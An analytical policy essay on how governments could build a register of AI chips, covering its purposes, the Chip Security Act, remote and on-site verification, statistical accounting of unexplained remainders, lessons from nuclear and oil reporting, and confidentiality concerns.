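An official register of AI hardware could fill the gaps in private estimates if companies were legally required to report their chips or clusters and keep the entries up to date. A government setting one up must first decide what it is for, because the purpose determines how detailed the records must be. It must then decide what to count, who must report and under which law, how to check the reports, and how much to publish.

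### What the register is for

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early case for official data in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that traditional policymaking couldn't keep pace with AI, and that governments should develop their own ability to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Totals are enough for this kind of statistical purpose. A total that is 10% too low moves a forecast by only about six weeks at the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

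Enforcing export controls takes more detail than a national total, because officials need to know whether each exported chip is still where its licence allows. They can ignore chips that never leave the country. The Chip Security Act, a bill now close to becoming American law, is meant to help enforce these controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill responds to a congressional report which concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

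An international agreement to limit AI development would need the most detailed register. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Because a well-resourced state might try to cheat, the register would need to include chips that a country makes and uses at home.

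| Purpose | Records needed | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Totals by country, type of owner and chip model | Those at sites above a threshold |
| Export control | Serial number, location and user of each chip | Exported chips |
| Verifying an agreement | History of each chip from factory to scrapping | All AI chips in the member countries |

Sastry and colleagues list an international chip registry among four ways to give governments a better view of AI development. The others are estimates from public information, compulsory reports of training compute, and privacy-preserving monitoring of what chips are used for. They think hardware is a good target partly because a few companies dominate its supply chain, from chip design to the lithography machines that print the circuits. A register could therefore record most new chips at a few points in that chain. But the paper's 19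 authors disagree widely about which of its proposals, if any, are desirable.

### Following chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain, with data centres as a second line of evidence. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several sites can increasingly work together on one training run, so the size of a single building is less informative than it used to be. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate and come from a narrow supply chain.

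This argument is convincing for an agreement between rivals but much less so for statistics. Buildings stay in one place and already have electricity meters, so a statistics agency can survey them far more cheaply than it can track millions of chips through resale and repair. Missing a few small sites would hardly affect a national total.

### The unit and the threshold

A register should record things that people can count, such as chips of each model, and leave conversion to H100e for later. The conversion depends on the numerical precision used, and the preferred precision may change. Officials can then recalculate the whole series only if they have kept the original counts.

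They also need a legal definition of an AI chip. The latest public text of the Chip Security Act, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), narrows existing export-control categories to data-centre products. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The commerce secretary has to keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

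Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the register to protect individuals' privacy and spare small firms the paperwork. But Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement on training might have to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 7 MW of IT power. The American energy survey proposed in November would include it, since the survey starts at 1 MW, but the planned register of electricity customers above 50 MW would not. The abandoned American rule of 2024 would also have excluded it, because the rule's threshold was ten times the site's size.

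### Who has to report

No company in the chain knows everything the register needs.

| Who reports | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Models, serial numbers and first buyers | Later owners and locations |
| Server maker or distributor | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Where the buyer installed it |
| Owner | Purchases, resales and retirements | What a tenant does with the chips |
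| Data centre operator | Address, power use and deliveries | The chips inside a tenant's racks |
| User | How it divides its computing among projects | Where its cloud provider keeps the chips |

The chip's designer is the best source for its first entry in the register, since there are few designers and each has its own sales records. The seller and the buyer should then both report every transfer, so that officials can see at once if one of them hasn't. The register also needs separate fields for owner, host and user, so that officials don't count rented chips twice.

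The US Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required only companies with an export licence or similar authorisation to provide information for a record of chips. The 2026 amendment extends this requirement to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting chips. This is an improvement, because a chip may pass through several companies after the licensed exporter has sold it.

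Even a complete record of owners and locations wouldn't show what the chips are used for. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that developers track how they distribute their compute, as one of several signs of how far AI is taking over AI research. They expect companies to find this fairly easy. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of the figures, possibly as totals for the whole industry. If a developer moved 100,000 H100e from answering users' questions to research, this measure would show the change, but a hardware register would not.

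### The legal power

The law behind a register limits what officials can do with it. A statistics law can make a survey compulsory, but usually restricts the answers to statistical use, so officials can't use them to punish smugglers. Export law allows enforcement, but generally applies only to goods that cross a border. For an international agreement, each government would need a treaty and a domestic law that obliges its companies to report.

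The Chip Security Act relies on export law. Its text changed considerably between its introduction in May 2025 and the amendment of June 2026.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location checks on exported chips | An approved way of detecting diversion, such as location checks, audits or company attestations |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
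| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | At the Commerce Department's discretion, when a check fails |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Allowed | Allowed |
| Waiver | None | Possible after 30 days' notice to Congress |

Both versions let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, but neither requires it, so the law could pass and the department might never create a register. The 2026 amendment also doesn't require the department to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. If the American share of the world's AI chips is near the 75% that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, a register under this law would miss about three-quarters of the stock. That would make it unsuitable for counting the world's hardware, though it would still be useful against smuggling.

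The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Eastland's sources said the measure had changed very little. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

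### Checking the reports

Officials can check entries by visiting sites or remotely through the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. Remote checks require less access to sites, but the chips must be more secure because each one has to prove its identity with a secret key that nobody can extract.

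A remote check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km on its round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 km. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply this fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip wasn't in southern China. A slow reply proves little, since ordinary network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant.

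Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose 1% of the chips on a site's list are missing, and inspectors look for n serial numbers that they have picked at random. The chance that they notice at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the declared chips are missing, checking 299 randomly chosen serial numbers gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has declared 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1% are missing, they need to check about 3,000 serial numbers for the same chance. Sampling takes far less work than a full count, but it can't reveal undeclared chips because inspectors choose the serial numbers from the site's declared list.

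The timing of audits matters too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training and was reading the committee's version, but the June amendment has the same wording. The Commerce Department could easily fix this in its regulations.

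Insiders can report violations that inspectors miss. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. The bill still needed House approval.

#### Nvidia's own system

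Whether remote checks would work has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

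Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data about the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to an online service that Nvidia runs. The cloud company can then show American officials which chips it has and where they are.

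Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is under 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025, so the tool has not yet operated near full scale. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but hasn't disclosed penalties or a starting date for the requirement. The tool shows that tracking is technically possible when customers cooperate, but it is unknown how well it would detect diversion by customers who don't.

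### Balancing the accounts

Once a register has both production figures and site reports, officials can compare them:

remainder = chips made − chips retired − chips in transit or storage − chips found at declared sites

The table starts from Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100e. The other figures are invented for illustration. The last column gives each figure's standard error, assuming that officials know production to within 0.1%, site counts to within 0.5%, chips in transit to within 5% and retirements to within 25%.

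| | H100e | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 17,100,000 | 17,000 |
| Retired | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| In transit or storage | 1,200,000 | 60,000 |
| Found at declared sites | 15,529,000 | 78,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 171,000 | 112,000 |

The remainder is only 1% of production, but it is more than the 103,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023. Working together at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips in the remainder could do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 in about 51 days. So accounts that look excellent by the standards of economic statistics could still miss enough hardware for a large AI project.

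The remainder of 171,000 H100e could also be entirely error. If the errors are independent, its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 112,000 H100e, so the remainder is only about one and a half standard errors. For officials to detect a real gap 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 370,000 H100e.

Serial numbers would help much more than better estimates. Totals show officials only that there is a gap, not what caused it. If officials had serial numbers, they could list the specific chips unaccounted for and ask the last reported owner of each one where it is. Duplicate entries would also be obvious. Epoch AI's double count of Oracle's chips was almost six times as large as the remainder in this example.

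The task gets harder as the stock of hardware grows. If the stock reaches 50 million H100e, missing 1% of it will leave 500,000 H100e unaccounted for. To keep that amount below 100,000, officials would have to account for 99.8% of the hardware, compared with 99.4% for a stock of 17.1 million.

#### Accounting for what the chips do

An agreement that limited the size of training runs would need a record of how chips are used, as well as a register of the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a record of their chips' work and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A verifier could check the record by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

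Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2024 American rule. An H100 running at a third of its peak 8-bit speed does about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the limit equals about 42 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier would have to confirm the use of about 42% of them. Over a year the site has 876 million, and the unconfirmed share would have to stay below 5%, because unconfirmed hours accumulate. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this kind of verification looks difficult and that most of the methods they discuss need years of development.

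### Lessons from nuclear material and oil

Governments already run two international reporting systems that resemble forms a chip register could take. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks accounts of nuclear material to confirm that countries aren't diverting it to weapons. The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), which began in 2001 as an oil data exercise, collects monthly national figures to make energy markets more transparent. The staff and cost figures in the table are approximate.

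| | Nuclear material accounting | JODI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements with individual states | Voluntary participation |
| What countries report | Material at each site, and every change | Monthly totals for production, demand, trade and stocks |
| Staff | Several hundred at the IAEA, including about 300 inspectors | A small secretariat, with national statisticians doing most of the work |
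| Cost | About €150 million a year from the IAEA's regular budget | Mostly met from national statistics budgets |
| Independent checks | Inspections, seals and cameras | Comparison with other statistics, but no inspections |
| Typical errors | Uncertain measurements of material in processing | Missing, late and revised figures, especially for stocks |

Nuclear accountants calculate a remainder in the same way, and call it material unaccounted for. Their measurements are harder because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid and some of it sticks to the pipes. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is about 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that a shortfall of 206 kg had built up at the Tokai plant over 25 years. They later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay. Chips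 don't dissolve or decay, so a register that identifies each one could avoid this kind of error.

AI chips are ordinary commercial products, which plutonium has never been. Companies resell chips, move them between buildings and replace them when they fail, so a chip register would have to cover many more owners and record many more changes than a plutonium register. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison with uranium.

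Oil statistics don't trace individual barrels, so discrepancies can be hard to explain. In 1998 the International Energy Agency's figures for supply exceeded those for consumption and stock changes by hundreds of millions of barrels, which became known as the "missing barrels". The totals alone couldn't show whether the oil was in unreported storage or the agency had overestimated production or underestimated demand. JODI remains useful because its readers mostly want to know about trends, and it colour-codes its figures by reliability. A statistical register of chips could work in the same way at modest cost, but an agreement between rivals would need something much closer to the nuclear model.

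### Confidentiality and publication

Companies' main objection to a register will probably be that it would expose trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues also list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing compute. A register could limit this risk by giving each group only the details it needs. An inspector needs serial numbers and an address, a foreign government may need only proof that a chip is in an approved region, and the public needs totals. Location checks suit this approach because they can confirm a chip's general area without revealing the building.

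Totals can also reveal confidential data when one company dominates them. Google owned nearly all TPUs at the end of 2025, so publishing the number of TPUs would have disclosed Google's holdings. Statistics offices therefore withhold any figure that comes from too few companies or mostly from one. This rule would often apply to AI chips. Officials could publish the combined capacity of all American hyperscalers, for instance, but probably not a separate figure for each type of chip.

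Delaying publication is another way to protect companies, but totals go out of date quickly in a market that grows this fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a total that is six months old is about 37% below the current one, and a total that is three months old is about 20% below.

A useful publication would give the number of chips by country and generation, the share in operation, and the combined capacity of sites in each size class. It should also state what share of companies reported and how much officials revised the previous figures. Without the share of companies that reported, readers can't tell growth from better reporting, a problem the European Union's energy figures already have.

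Under Nvidia's system, Nvidia holds the detailed records, so it can still see its customers' equipment after selling it. A government register would give that power to officials instead, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of such schemes. They recommend procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies to include.

### Other objections

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. The IAEA's inspection budget comes to about €115,000 for each of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations it covers. At that rate, inspecting the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW that Pilz and Heim estimated for 2023 would cost roughly €40 million to €150 million a year. Many of those sites have few AI chips, though the number of sites has grown since. By comparison, the 171,000 H100e in the accounting example would cost about $4.4 billion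 at 2025 prices. Companies would have costs too, but American officials expect each response to their energy survey to take 8.7 hours, which suggests that a yearly form need not be a heavy burden.

A register's list of sites could help someone plan a theft or an attack. For the largest data centres, it would add little to what is already public, because Epoch AI publishes the location and estimated capacity of dozens of them. The danger is greater for small sites and for details such as rack positions, which a register doesn't need. Officials can reduce the risk by keeping addresses separate from chip records and publishing neither. Some risk would remain, and the theft of one central database would be worse than a leak of any single company's records. This is a good reason to collect only what the register's purpose requires.

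Chips already in use are harder to add to the register than new ones, and there are millions of them. Owners can still declare what they have, and inspectors can confirm it. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's chips from the Hopper generation onwards, though TecnoAndroid notes that it can cryptographically confirm the authenticity of only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that owners could attach to existing chips, and think one version might take less than two years to design and test. Any older chips missing from the register will matter less each year, since chips sold before 2024 already make up only 8% of the total.

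Countries that refuse to join would leave a bigger gap. Exporters could still record what they sell to those countries, but not where the chips go next, and nobody outside a non-member country would count the chips it makes for itself. Huawei alone made an estimated 530,000 H100e in 2025, three times the remainder in the accounting example. Hardware is concentrated enough that an agreement would depend mainly on a few governments. But without China, a register could support statistics and export controls but could not verify a worldwide limit.

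Finally, some hardware will always fall outside the definition. Gaming chips can do AI calculations, and better algorithms let developers do more with the same equipment. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little computing power. Officials can keep the register up to date with new chips by reviewing the definition regularly, and they can track total sales of excluded products without tracing each one. But no hardware threshold would reliably cover dangerous models that need only a few chips, so governments would have to monitor them another way.
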